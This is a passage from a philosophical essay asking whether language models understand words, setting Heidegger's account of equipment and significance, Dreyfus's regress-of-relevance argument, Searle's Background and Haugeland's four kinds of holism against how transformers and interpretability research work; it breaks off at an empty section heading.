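# Do Language Models Understand Words? Heidegger, Dreyfus and the Evidence from Inside the Models

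## What is being asked, and how a language model handles words

Philosophers of language and mind ask whether a language model understands a sentence such as "This hammer is too heavy", and in recent years the people who build and test these models have asked this too. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It can define "hammer" about as well as a dictionary does. A roofer who hears the sentence from a workmate also grasps that this hammer is wrong for these small nails or for a tired arm, that there may be a lighter one in the van, and that somebody ought to go and get it. The dictionary entries for "hammer", "too" and "heavy" contain none of this. What does a speaker grasp that a dictionary does not supply?

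The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, argued that words mean something only to a being who already lives in a world of skills, practices, purposes and concerns. People take these for granted when they make sense of words and things, and together they are usually called the background. Dreyfus, who died in 2017, directed the argument at programs that followed explicit rules. Language models work differently, so it is an open question how much of the argument applies to them.

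Specialists disagree about the answer. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Although the models of 2022 are long out of date, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, still find researchers starkly polarised, partly because they use words like "understanding" in different senses and seldom say which they mean.

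### From words to numbers

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached to it, its weight. Every unit adds up its inputs in proportion to the weights and passes a result on to the next layer of units. To train a language model, developers run the network on a stretch of text, have it compute a probability for every item that might come next, and then adjust the weights slightly so that the item which really did come next would have received a higher probability. They repeat this over bodies of text that often run to trillions of words. In symbols, the network computes

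P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", the highest probability might go to "be". To generate text, the software selects a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the fragments need not match prefixes, roots or suffixes. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that the software that prepares text for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". For its predecessor, GPT-3, "940" was one token and "941" was two, which partly explains why such models had trouble with arithmetic.

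For each token the network stores a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The reasoning behind these vectors goes back to the 1950s, when the linguist Zellig Harris suggested that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. J. R. Firth made this a slogan: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Training applies the idea by pushing the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts towards each other. The standard measure of how close two vectors are is their cosine similarity. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives the formula, which multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results to get the inner product, and divides that by the length of each vector.

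cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Suppose, with invented figures and only two numbers per word, that the vector for "hammer" is (4, 3) and the vector for "mallet" is (3, 4). The inner product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Each vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If "coffee" is (3, −4), its inner product with "hammer" is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own, but the calculation is the same. A value of 0.96 would reflect the fact that "hammer" and "mallet" appear in similar sentences, not any experience of using the tools.

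One fixed vector per word is not enough. "Bank" needs different treatment beside "river" and beside "loan", and "hammer" can be a tool, a bone in the ear or something an athlete throws. Earlier systems, which used only fixed vectors, also lost track of word order when they averaged the vectors in a phrase, so "a law book" and "a book law" came out identical. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, deals with both problems by revising the vectors as they pass through its layers. At each layer, an operation called attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, in most models only the ones before it. To set the weights, the network transforms the vectors in ways it has learned and then takes inner products of the kind just calculated. The larger the inner product, the more one token contributes to another. In "The student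 chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can pick up information from "class". An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. By the later layers, the activation for a word reflects much of the passage around it.

Language models are first trained to predict the next token. This produces a network that continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else, so developers train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure marks them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Leading models now learn through this kind of training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many models take images as well as text. Developers also connect them to search engines,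 databases and other programs, so that an output can change something outside the conversation and the consequences come back as new input.

GPT-3 could fairly be described as trained on text alone, but some newer language models can't. An argument that rests on what text leaves out therefore needs checking against the specific model. Including photographs in the training data doesn't settle whether pictures and software tools give a model anything like a roofer's familiarity with hammers.

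The fact that language models are trained to predict tokens also does not prove that they understand nothing. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. Models go through later stages of training too, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favours reproduction, for example, but animals do many things besides reproduce. The sceptic may still be right about language models, but to find out, one has to look at what the trained network does.

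### Meaning, grasp and consciousness

Someone who asks whether a language model understands may be asking whether its output has meaning, whether the model grasps that meaning, or whether it is conscious.

A device can produce meaningful output without understanding it, as a station loudspeaker does when it announces that a train is late. Whether a language model's output has meaning is disputed. Sceptics start from the point that someone who knew no words of a language could not learn it from a dictionary, because each entry leads only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text is in much the same position and cannot produce genuinely meaningful output. The philosopher Emma Borg, in one of the replies that Millière and Buckner survey, holds that a model's words inherit their meaning from the community whose texts it was trained on. She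 adds that the model still lacks "original intentionality", the capacity to have states that are about something without borrowing this from an interpreter. On her view, the sentence "This hammer is too heavy" has its usual meaning when a model produces it, but the model does not understand it.

Dreyfus's argument applies to the remaining question of grasp, which is what it takes for someone, or something, to understand meaningful sentences. Nobody doubts that a dictionary is full of such sentences. The meaning of the output matters here only where a particular argument about grasp depends on it.

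Consciousness here means having any experience at all. Millière and Buckner treat it separately from meaning, and report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. For most words, we can discuss whether a model grasps them without deciding whether it is conscious. This is harder with a word like "tickle", an example from Mitchell and Krakauer. People know what it means because they have bodies and have felt it, whereas a language model can use the word without ever having had the sensation. If understanding "tickle" requires having felt one, then whether a model understands the word depends partly on whether it is conscious. "Hammer" is a more useful test case, because what a roofer knows about hammers has more to do with what they are for than with how they feel.

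### Meaning holism

Dreyfus's argument is a version of meaning holism, the view that a word has its meaning only through its place in a larger whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives a strict formulation, on which changing the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others. In its example, the inferences people make link "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", and chains like this connect every word in the language to every other. The opposite view is atomism, on which each word has its meaning independently. Molecularism falls between the two and ties a word's meaning to those of a few closely related words, as "kill" is tied to "cause" and "die".

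The main argument for holism has two premises. The first is that some of the inferences people draw with a word must be part of its meaning. The second is that if some are, all are, because nobody has found an agreed way to separate inferences that belong to the meaning from those that merely reflect people's beliefs. Atomists usually reject the first premise, while molecularists accept it and reject the second.

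The standard objection is that holism makes meaning too unstable. On the strict view, if I learn that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo, I change what I mean by "elephant" and by every other word. Two people who differed over a single fact would never mean the same thing by any word, so they could not properly disagree. Many holists reply that identical meanings are too much to ask for and that communication needs only similar ones. This reply fits word vectors well, since cosine similarity comes in degrees, but measuring the similarity of two vectors does not yet give an account of the similarity of two meanings.

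Whether holism is an obstacle for language models depends on what the whole contains. Block (1998), in *Holism*, describes the doctrine in terms of a web of beliefs or sentences. If that is the whole, a model trained on an enormous number of sentences has a great deal of evidence about it, so holism is no obstacle and may even count in the model's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among theories that lead to holism, those that identify a word's meaning with its distribution in a body of text, and it associates these theories with language models. Dreyfus had in mind a wider whole that includes skills and practices that are not beliefs and that people may never have put into words, so a system could have every sentence ever written and still lack part of it.

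### The empirical claim and the constitutive claim

Saying that understanding requires the background can mean two things. The empirical claim is that a system without the background will fail at tasks that people manage. If asked to deal with the heavy hammer, it will sooner or later do something no roofer would do. The constitutive claim is that having the background is part of understanding, however well a system performs. A machine without it might fetch the right hammer every time and still not understand the request.

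The older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" mark a roughly parallel distinction. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, uses "weak AI" for the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and "strong AI" for the hypothesis that machines that do so would really be thinking. The chapter discusses Dreyfus under weak AI, as someone who doubted what machines could do, and replies that engineers had since taken many of his concerns into account. John Searle is the usual example of a critic of strong AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he was arguing against the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and no amount of good performance would have answered his objection.

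Dreyfus is harder to classify. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, his long-standing opponent, said in an interview that Dreyfus, unlike Searle, was willing to commit himself to testable claims, and had predicted that computers would never play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the record and found no such prediction. Dreyfus doubted what was feasible in practice by the methods he knew of, but allowed that a computer could in principle play the game. Later Heideggerians have often abandoned such forecasts. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that Dreyfus was often sceptical that the engineering would work, but instead makes an objection that would hold even if language models never made a mistake: they capture context by calculating which words are close to which, where a person would care about what matters.

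It is sometimes reasonable to hold a claim that success cannot refute. Russell and Norvig note that chemists accepted artificial urea as urea because it had the right physical properties. They also cite Dennett's remark that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because it would not have been made in the right place in the right way. Someone who defends the constitutive claim holds that understanding, like the wine, takes more than matching results, and needs to argue for this. Without an argument, the claim risks becoming a decision about how to use the word "understand".

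The record of earlier programs and the results of behavioural tests bear directly on the empirical claim, which is a prediction about performance. A system that succeeds without the background counts against it. This evidence has little bearing on the constitutive claim, which already allows that such a system could succeed. The constitutive claim has to be judged mostly by philosophical argument, though comparisons with human speakers can help. If people who lack some part of the usual background still understand the words in question, that part is not necessary for understanding them.

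Even for the empirical claim, a good test score can be misleading. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model from Google, had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. It did nearly as well as people, but researchers found that words such as "not" helped to give away the correct option. When they altered the test to remove such clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that held intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most philosophers would say that such a machine is not intelligent. Language models are not such tables, since they produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, but the example shows why the process behind an answer matters as well as the answer.

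Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's internal states stand for and how they produce its output. Researchers can record every activation in a model whose weights they have, but an activation is a long list of numbers with no labels. They therefore look for patterns that vary with a recognisable property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They often do this by training a small second model, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. Because a pattern can carry information that the network never uses, they also intervene by changing the activation and observing whether the output changes to match. A pattern that carries information about something and that the network uses is called an internal representation. Finding one can show that a correct answer did not come from a superficial clue, which bears on the empirical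 claim. How it bears on the constitutive claim depends on what one thinks understanding requires. Philosophers who think it requires a structured model of the world can look for one among the activations, but those who think something must matter to the system must first explain what would count as finding that.

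## Heidegger's description of everyday practice and Dreyfus's argument from it

Dreyfus took his account of the background from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927, English translation 1962). Heidegger started from people busy with something, such as a shoemaker at work or somebody hammering, whereas most philosophers since Descartes had started from a mind that looks out at objects and had asked how its ideas could be true of them. He called the kind of being that people have *Dasein*, a common German word for existence. He thought that Dasein always finds itself in a world it already knows its way around, and that detached observation is a special case that depends on this familiarity.

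### Equipment, significance and words

The main analysis is in the part of the book that opens with the chapter *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein*. Heidegger calls the things people use "equipment". Each piece of equipment is for something, but only in relation to other pieces. He argues that someone who enters a room first encounters it as a place to live in and only then picks out the table, the lamp and the walls.

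A person using a hammer well pays little attention to it because she is focused on the job. Heidegger calls the hammer's way of being during such use readiness-to-hand. Presence-at-hand is the way of being of an object that somebody merely observes and describes by its properties. Dreyfus (1991), in *Being-in-the-World*, a commentary on the first division of *Being and Time*, illustrates the difference with Heidegger's own example, from section 33, of a hammer that is too heavy. "Too heavy" describes the hammer in relation to a job. Only when the worker disregards the job does she have in front of her an object that weighs 500 grams. The hammer weighs that much whatever anyone wants to do with it, and nobody could work out from the weight alone that it is too heavy. Heidegger adds that a worker can make the same point without saying anything, by putting the hammer aside and taking a different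 one.

We notice equipment mostly when something goes wrong with it. Heidegger lists tools that turn out to be unusable, tools that are missing and things that get in the way. A roofer who can't find his hammer sees what it was for and what depended on it, such as securing the half-fixed batten and finishing before it rains. These connections had guided his work all along, although he had not been thinking about them.

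Heidegger gives the example of a hammer, which is for hammering. Hammering is for fastening things, and fastening them is for protection against bad weather. The protection is for the sake of giving Dasein shelter. This last step differs from the others because shelter is a way for somebody to live, rather than another tool for a job. Heidegger holds that every chain of this kind ends in such a "for-the-sake-of-which". He calls the whole web of "in order to" and "for the sake of" relations "significance", and it gives the world its structure. "World" here is meant as in "the world of business", not as the physical universe.

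Heidegger writes that language rests on the meanings people find in things, and that they can find these meanings because they are already familiar with significance. In section 34 he adds that talk articulates an intelligibility that is already there. On this view, people don't start with bare sounds and attach meanings to them afterwards. A roofer who says "hammer" is naming something whose place in a web of purposes is already familiar to him.

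Heidegger himself raises the possibility of writing down the relations that make a hammer what it is, and he allows that one can take significance "formally in the sense of a system of Relations". A programmer could store the hammer's chain as four entries, each linking two items. But Heidegger warns that formalising the relations levels them off, so that what they are for someone who lives among them may be lost. He says that they "resist any sort of mathematical functionalization". In the programmer's list, "the protection is for the sake of shelter" has the same form as "the head is made of steel", even though shelter gives someone whose roof leaks a reason to climb a ladder.

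This is a considerable concession, because if significance has a formal structure, a machine might reproduce that structure and much of the competent behaviour that goes with it. On Heidegger's account, the machine would still not live among the relations. That supports a constitutive claim, about what understanding is, more directly than a prediction that the machine will fail. Dreyfus notes that the passage is cautious. He thinks Heidegger knew he could not prove that formal models must fail, and believed only that a correct description makes their success look highly implausible.

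### The regress of relevance

Dreyfus based an argument about computers on Heidegger's description. In the 1960s and 1970s, most AI researchers tried to give machines common sense by storing facts and rules. Dreyfus (2007) writes in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, was convinced that a few million facts about objects and their functions would be enough.

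Dreyfus thought that storing facts was less difficult than determining which of them matter at a given moment, which is called the relevance problem. In one version of it, the frame problem, a program has to determine which of its stored facts it must update when something in the world changes.

Dreyfus also thought it would not help to store what each object is for. The label "for hammering" is one more fact about the hammer, and it leaves out the nails, the building work and the skill of using the tool. He made the same point about lamps, which can have any shape or material and need not do the same job, since a night-light and a traffic light are both lamps. People recognise a lamp by its role in relation to other things, and only then examine what it is made of.

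Put together from the 1991 and 2007 works, the argument runs as follows.

1. A stored fact is of use to a system only if the system can tell whether the fact is relevant to the situation it is in.
2. The fact does not settle this by itself. A system that has nothing but stored facts and rules therefore needs a further rule, which states when the fact is relevant.
3. The further rule is of use only if the system can tell whether it applies to the present situation. For that the system needs another rule, and so on without end.
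4. So a system that has nothing but stored facts and rules can never settle what is relevant.
5. People do settle what is relevant, usually at once.
6. So people must at some point rely on something other than stored facts and rules. Dreyfus holds that this is skill, a readiness to respond to situations in suitable ways that people build up through experience.

Minsky's best-known proposal shows how the regress is supposed to arise. In 1973 he suggested that programs should store knowledge in units called frames. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, an engineer, quotes Minsky's definition of a frame as "a data-structure for representing a stereotyped situation", such as going to a child's birthday party. The top levels of a frame hold what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for the details of the particular case.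 The programmer fills these slots in advance with "default" values, which the program uses until it receives different information.

Suppose the top level of the birthday frame holds the fact that a child has a birthday, and the frame has slots for guests, presents and food, with cake as the default food. If a story about the party mentions candles, the program can assume they are on the cake and ignore whatever else it has stored about candles, such as their use in power cuts and churches. But the program must first establish that the story is about a birthday party. Balloons, cake and a dozen children would also fit a school fair or the opening of a toy shop. To choose between these, the program needs a way to recognise each kind of situation. If it uses another frame for this, it must also recognise when to use that frame. Dreyfus calls this a "regress of frames for recognizing relevant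 frames for recognizing relevant facts".

Even the right frame may leave out the fact that matters most. In Dreyfus's example, somebody betting on a horse race can usually consider just the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. Occasionally, though, it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced bettor who learns such a fact sees that it is relevant, but nobody could have listed all such facts beforehand, because almost anything can be relevant to anything else in the right circumstances. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was otherwise sympathetic to computational accounts of the mind, conceded in 1983 that nobody knew how to write a program that would apply a whole system of beliefs to a single question.

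Another version of the argument concerns search time. To find what is relevant to a hammer, a program might follow every link from "hammer" in its database, to nails and houses but also to doorbells, murder weapons and the strength-testing machines at circuses. Everything the programmer adds to the database, including rules for guiding the search, makes the search longer. Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who later lost faith in this approach, tried limiting how long the program could search from a given starting point. Dreyfus objected that what one can think of quickly is not the same as what matters now. For a person, what matters now depends on what she was just doing and what she is about to do, whereas the program has to work out its situation afresh each time.

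Steps 1 to 4 hold only for a system that has to consult a rule before it can apply any rule. No working computer has to do this, because its circuits carry out the next instruction without looking up another instruction on whether to do so. A programmer can likewise make the birthday frame switch on whenever the words "birthday" and "invitation" appear together, which stops the regress. Dreyfus can reply that a fixed trigger will misfire, for instance when somebody uses an old birthday invitation as a bookmark. He may well be right, but this is an empirical claim about how well fixed triggers work, not a proof that selection cannot start.

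Step 6 also leaves open what people rely on, except that it must be something other than a stored fact or rule. An experienced roofer's habits fit that description, but so do electronic circuits and the weights of a neural network. Dreyfus needs further support to conclude that people rely on skills of the human kind.

### Whether the background consists of beliefs

Dreyfus drew part of his argument from a dispute between Heidegger and Heidegger's teacher, Edmund Husserl. A defender of stored knowledge can say that skills are really beliefs and rules that people have stopped noticing. Husserl had worked out a position of this kind in great detail. He held that the mind is directed at a thing through a meaning, which includes a rule for which features of that type of thing are fixed and which may vary within limits. Dreyfus and Dreyfus note that this closely resembles a frame with its top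 level and default values. Husserl thought that everything else a person takes for granted was a very complex system of beliefs, which a philosopher could in principle step back from and describe.

Husserl spent some twenty-five years on the description. He found that describing each type of object involved more and more of what people know about the everyday world, and at seventy-five he called himself a perpetual beginner and his project an "infinite task". Dreyfus, unlike Husserl, concluded that the project was mistaken. He argued that if familiarity with the world consists of dispositions to respond, there is no body of common-sense knowledge to write out, and the task is "not infinite but hopelessly misguided".

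Dreyfus called Husserl's position theoretical holism because the whole is a network of beliefs, some of them tacit. He had already contrasted this with practical holism in a 1980 essay, "Holism and Hermeneutics", with the philosopher W. V. Quine as the example of a theoretical holist. A practical holist agrees that beliefs have meaning only in relation to one another, but adds that they have it only against a background of skills and practices that are not beliefs. A roofer believes that rain rots timber. He also knows how hard to hit a nail, when it has gone in far enough and how close he can stand to a workmate swinging a hammer. Unlike his belief about rain, his swing can't be true or false, though it can be good or bad.

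Two observations favour practical holism. The first is that attempts to state the physics everybody knows, such as how water behaves when somebody tips a cup, have produced formulas so complex that a child is unlikely to have them in mind. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that children instead play with liquids and solids for years and learn what to do in a vast number of typical cases. The second observation concerns how people acquire skills. In *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen* (knowledge of the world), Masís recounts the Dreyfus brothers' five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. The novice follows explicit rules that ignore the context. With practice the learner comes to recognise features of real situations that the rules did not mention, and the expert mostly sees what to do without deliberating. If this is right, people follow rules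 when they begin to learn a skill, and there is no reason to assume that experts still follow them unconsciously.

Neither observation shows that the background cannot be codified. A set of rules may describe what people do even if they act without using it, just as Newton's equations describe the planets' orbits although the planets don't calculate them. Dreyfus needs the stronger conclusion when he writes that one could not spell out the background practices so that a computer could represent them. He tends to present the two claims together without deriving one from the other. He and his brother are more careful in their joint article, where they say only that common sense "might well be" know-how and that everyday physics may have no theoretical structure to find.

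Searle, the critic of strong AI, came to a similar idea from another direction. He argued that a person can mean something, or have a belief about something, only because she has capacities that are not themselves meanings or beliefs, which he called the Background. His best-known illustration uses the verb "cut". People fetch a mower when asked to cut the grass and a knife when asked to cut the cake, although the dictionary meaning of "cut" is the same in both requests and speakers don't specify how to cut. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Searle also noted that ordinary language has no good vocabulary for the Background. Words like "assumption" and "presupposition" are misleading because they suggest that people represent the Background to themselves.

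Dreyfus and Searle taught joint seminars for a time. According to Masís, their views became less close when Dreyfus began to describe Searle as a kind of Husserlian, which Searle did not appreciate. Searle took the background to be a set of mental capacities, while Dreyfus thought it was also in the tools, institutions and shared practices of a society, which no individual mind contains. Searle's version shows that one can accept such a background without accepting Heidegger's philosophy. It also makes the background sound more like something a single system could have on its own.

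### From human experience to every possible understander

Most of Dreyfus's evidence is phenomenological, meaning careful descriptions of how things appear to people. In a typical example, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of her classroom and attends to the chalk on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She never has to infer that writing "open windows" on the board will leave the windows as they were. The frame problem does not arise for her, because past experience has shaped what stands out to her.

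Such a description is good evidence that people do not consciously work through a list of facts, but much weaker evidence about what goes on in their brains. Dreyfus held that skilled people move to reduce a felt tension between themselves and the situation. He answered the objection that we often feel no such tension by noting in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that an airport radio beacon guides a plane even though it is silent while the plane stays on course. That reply is fair, but it lets a defender of tacit rules say that such rules also guide people without being experienced, and so would be missing from the description.

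Dreyfus therefore looked to neuroscience as well. He relied on Walter Freeman, who had recorded activity in the olfactory bulb of rabbits, the part of the brain that first processes smells. Freeman reported that each smell a rabbit had learned corresponded to a pattern of activity across the whole bulb. The pattern depended on what the smell had meant for the animal in the past, and when the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the others shifted. Freeman concluded that the bulb holds no fixed representations. Dreyfus thought this might explain how a brain picks up significance directly, though he added that it remained to be seen whether Freeman was right.

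Dreyfus also accepted Freeman's claim that a digital computer can model these patterns, so he no longer saw computation itself as the obstacle. He now argued that the obstacle was the way things matter to people because of their bodies, needs, pleasures, pains and culture. A program would need a detailed model of all this to learn to act intelligently in the human world, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one. This is an empirical claim about a system that has to learn from its own dealings with things.

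Heidegger argues, more radically, that a chair standing against a wall does not touch it, even if the gap between them is zero, because the wall is not the sort of thing a chair can encounter. On his view, only a being that already has a world can touch anything. This is a constitutive claim about what kind of thing a chair is, so moving the chair would make no difference. A sceptic might likewise say that a machine that stores "hammer" next to "nail" has put two items side by side but has not related them as a roofer does.

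This argument applies to every machine only if no machine can have a world, and a description of how people have theirs does not show that. It describes one way of understanding hammers, the only way we know from the inside. Heidegger's analysis supports the claim that hammers could not exist without beings who want shelter and build things, since without them there would be only lumps of steel on sticks. It does not follow that understanding the word "hammer" requires sharing those purposes, since a lifelong pacifist can understand the word "bayonet".

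Dreyfus can answer that the pacifist has purposes of her own and shares with soldiers the wider background of human concerns on which military life builds. Her case therefore does not show that a system with no purposes could understand "bayonet". But it does narrow what a defender of the constitutive claim has to establish, which is that understanding a word requires having some purposes, not necessarily the ones the word involves.

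### Systems without explicit rules

The regress starts at step 2, which assumes that a system has only stored facts and rules to go on. A language model has plenty of information in its weights, but not as a list of facts that someone wrote and the model searches. Attention partly fills the role intended for relevance rules, since the weight it gives to each earlier word varies from passage to passage. The software that runs the network does follow explicit rules, but they are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for dealing with hammers or birthday parties. The regress in its original form therefore does not apply to language models, though only tests can show whether they pick out what matters as well as people do.

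Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that neural networks, if they fulfilled their promise, might show that Heidegger was right and that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory of the world. They still worried about generalisation, because there are always several ways to extend what a network has learned to new cases. After 2, 4, 8, for example, the next number could be 16, if each number is double the one before, or 14, if the steps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. The Dreyfuses argued that a network that learned from its own experience would share that sense only if it also had human needs, desires and emotions and a body that could get hurt.

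Language models fall between the cases the Dreyfuses considered. Their designers do not specify each correct association, and the models do not learn mainly from needs and injuries of their own. They learn from what people have written, which reflects people's sense of what is reasonable throughout. The Dreyfuses' condition may still hold for whatever people never put into words, but it is much less obvious that a system must share human needs to generalise as people do.

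Dreyfus read Heidegger's remark about functionalization narrowly, as applying to formal models, by which he meant abstract structures that somebody must specify in full, independently of what they model and of any dispositions for dealing with it. A neural network is a mathematical function, but nobody specifies the relations in a language model that way. They come from sentences that people wrote while dealing with roofs and weather. Only Heidegger's point about living among the relations still applies, because a model could reproduce the structure of significance in great detail without anything being for its sake.

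### Whether Dreyfus read Heidegger correctly

Several readers of Heidegger think that Dreyfus reduced understanding to practical skill. His reading has support in Heidegger's texts. In a note to the 2007 essay, he cited a lecture course in which Heidegger says that by "understanding" he means a kind of know-how. He also pointed out that the German word for Dasein's "ability-to-be" contains the verb *können*, to be able or to know how. Dreyfus first took readiness-to-hand to be a property of tools as a class of objects, but later decided that it describes only how things solicit us to act while we are using them. By then he doubted that Heidegger, at his best, would call a hammer in a drawer ready-to-hand.

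Masís agrees with Dreyfus that describing experience comes before logical analysis, and that much of our grasp of the world is not propositional. But he doubts that absorbed coping, Dreyfus's term for skilled activity done without reflection, gives an adequate account of the background. Passages in *Being and Time* support his doubt. When Heidegger lists the ways in which people are involved with the world, he includes considering and discussing alongside producing and using. He says that his reason for choosing the term "concern" was not that Dasein is largely practical. He also describes observation as a form of concern that is just as basic as the kind of sight that guides action. The word "practice", which is central to Dreyfus's interpretation, is not a prominent term in the book.

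Heidegger wrote that words rest on significance, but he later noted beside that sentence in his own copy that it was untrue, and that language is not an extra storey built on top. If the note is right, practice is not a foundation that is complete before anybody speaks. A system that learns from language would then have access to part of what makes the world intelligible, and not merely to labels for it.

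If the critics are correct, the regress argument is unaffected, because it concerns rules and relevance and does not depend on Heidegger. But there is less reason to think that the missing ingredient is bodily skill. If understanding, for Heidegger, is mainly a grasp of the possibilities for the sake of which a person lives, then a robot with a roofer's manual skill might still lack it, and bodily skill might not be necessary for it.

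Dreyfus came close to granting this. In another note to the same essay, he says he is discussing only the kind of significance that people share with animals, and he sets aside the specifically human kind, which depends on "the stand they take on their own being". Freeman's rabbits had the first kind. They could find a carrot and respond to it as something to eat, but they did not understand the word "carrot". So even on Dreyfus's account, coping skill is not enough for understanding words. To find what is missing, his former student Haugeland looked to the end of Heidegger's chain, where somebody cares whether there is shelter.

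## Haugeland's argument that understanding requires caring

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), Haugeland asked what a machine would need in order to understand ordinary English. AI programs at the time still worked from stored facts and rules. His test, according to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on the essay, was whether a text enables the candidate to answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer. Haugeland argued that passing this test takes much more than knowing the words and grammar of each sentence. He distinguished four kinds of holism, each of which ties the understanding of a sentence to some larger whole.

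### Four kinds of holism

Interpreting behaviour as meaningful is holistic, because we interpret each part in light of the rest. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, describes Haugeland's example of a device that supposedly plays chess. Anyone who claims that it does must be able to identify its inputs and outputs, translate them reliably into moves, and let a sceptic play against it. A single output can't show that the device plays chess, because a move is legal or sensible only relative to the position on the board. The output counts as a certain queen move only if earlier outputs were certain knight and bishop moves. We interpret people in the same way. In the Lancaster notes, a man lying in the road might be tired or might be protesting against heavy lorries, but if we also suppose that he thinks he is in his bedroom, tiredness becomes the better explanation.

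Common-sense holism concerns what a reader already knows about the world. Haugeland's example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub, but nobody reads the sentence that way, because people know that a bathtub catches the drips from a wet coat, whereas a wet bathtub is no reason to put a coat in it. The relevance problem arises again with every sentence, since each may depend on a different piece of common sense. To understand "The box was in the pen", a reader has to know roughly how big boxes and pens are, and that some pens hold cattle or toddlers.

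Situation holism concerns the particular situation that a text describes. In Haugeland's example, a man called Khoja looks into a well, sees the moon there and decides to rescue it. He throws in a hook on a rope, and the hook catches on a hidden rock. He pulls until it comes loose and he falls on his back. From there he sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, the reader must keep track of both what is happening and what Khoja thinks is happening, which takes more than general knowledge about wells and reflections. When the hook comes loose, the reader knows that it has slipped off a rock, but Khoja believes he has freed the moon.

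Haugeland's existential holism is the claim that understanding some ordinary language requires having a self and a life at stake. He illustrated it with a story about a friend whose white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. Haugeland thought the story was funny mostly because she was embarrassed. He argued that only a being with a sense of itself can be embarrassed, and that this sense must matter to it and be open to being compromised. He added that German has several equivalents of "sheepish", some closer to "simple" or "stupid" and others to "bashful". A translator who did not see that the incident was embarrassing could not choose correctly between them.

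Haugeland also used one of Aesop's fables. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake takes revenge on the farm animals. The farmer then brings a gift and suggests that they are even and should be friends again. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A system that only added up the injuries might side with the farmer. To see why the snake is right, a reader has to know that a loss can matter in a way that no later event cancels.

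A machine with no life of its own could meet three of these demands. Chess computers already satisfy the holism of intentional interpretation. The programs of 1979 could not handle common-sense holism or situation holism, but neither requires anything to matter to the machine. The machine needs to apply the right knowledge to the raincoat and keep Khoja's beliefs separate from the facts. Lemelin accepts that current language models meet challenges of this kind. The remaining demand is existential holism, which is where Haugeland's diagnosis applies: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

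Haugeland thought that everyday language might be just as sophisticated as literature. If so, engineers can't deal with plain English first and leave jokes and fables for later. His view is plausible, because a child who hears that a classmate called the teacher "Mum" in front of everyone understands at once why that was awful, even though the sentence contains no difficult words and nobody mentions embarrassment.

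Haugeland's point about "sheepish" is an empirical claim that a translator with no sense of self will get the word wrong, or get it right only by luck. But a language model can also get it right by learning from its training data, which contain many scenes of people doing something undignified in public, along with the words writers use for how they felt. If a model reliably chooses the German word for "bashful", the empirical claim is false for this case. A defender can reply that the model still doesn't understand the story, but this is hard to reconcile with Haugeland's own test, which is only whether the candidate can answer the questions. To keep his conclusion, a defender needs an account of understanding that requires more than correct answers.

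### Responsibility for getting things right

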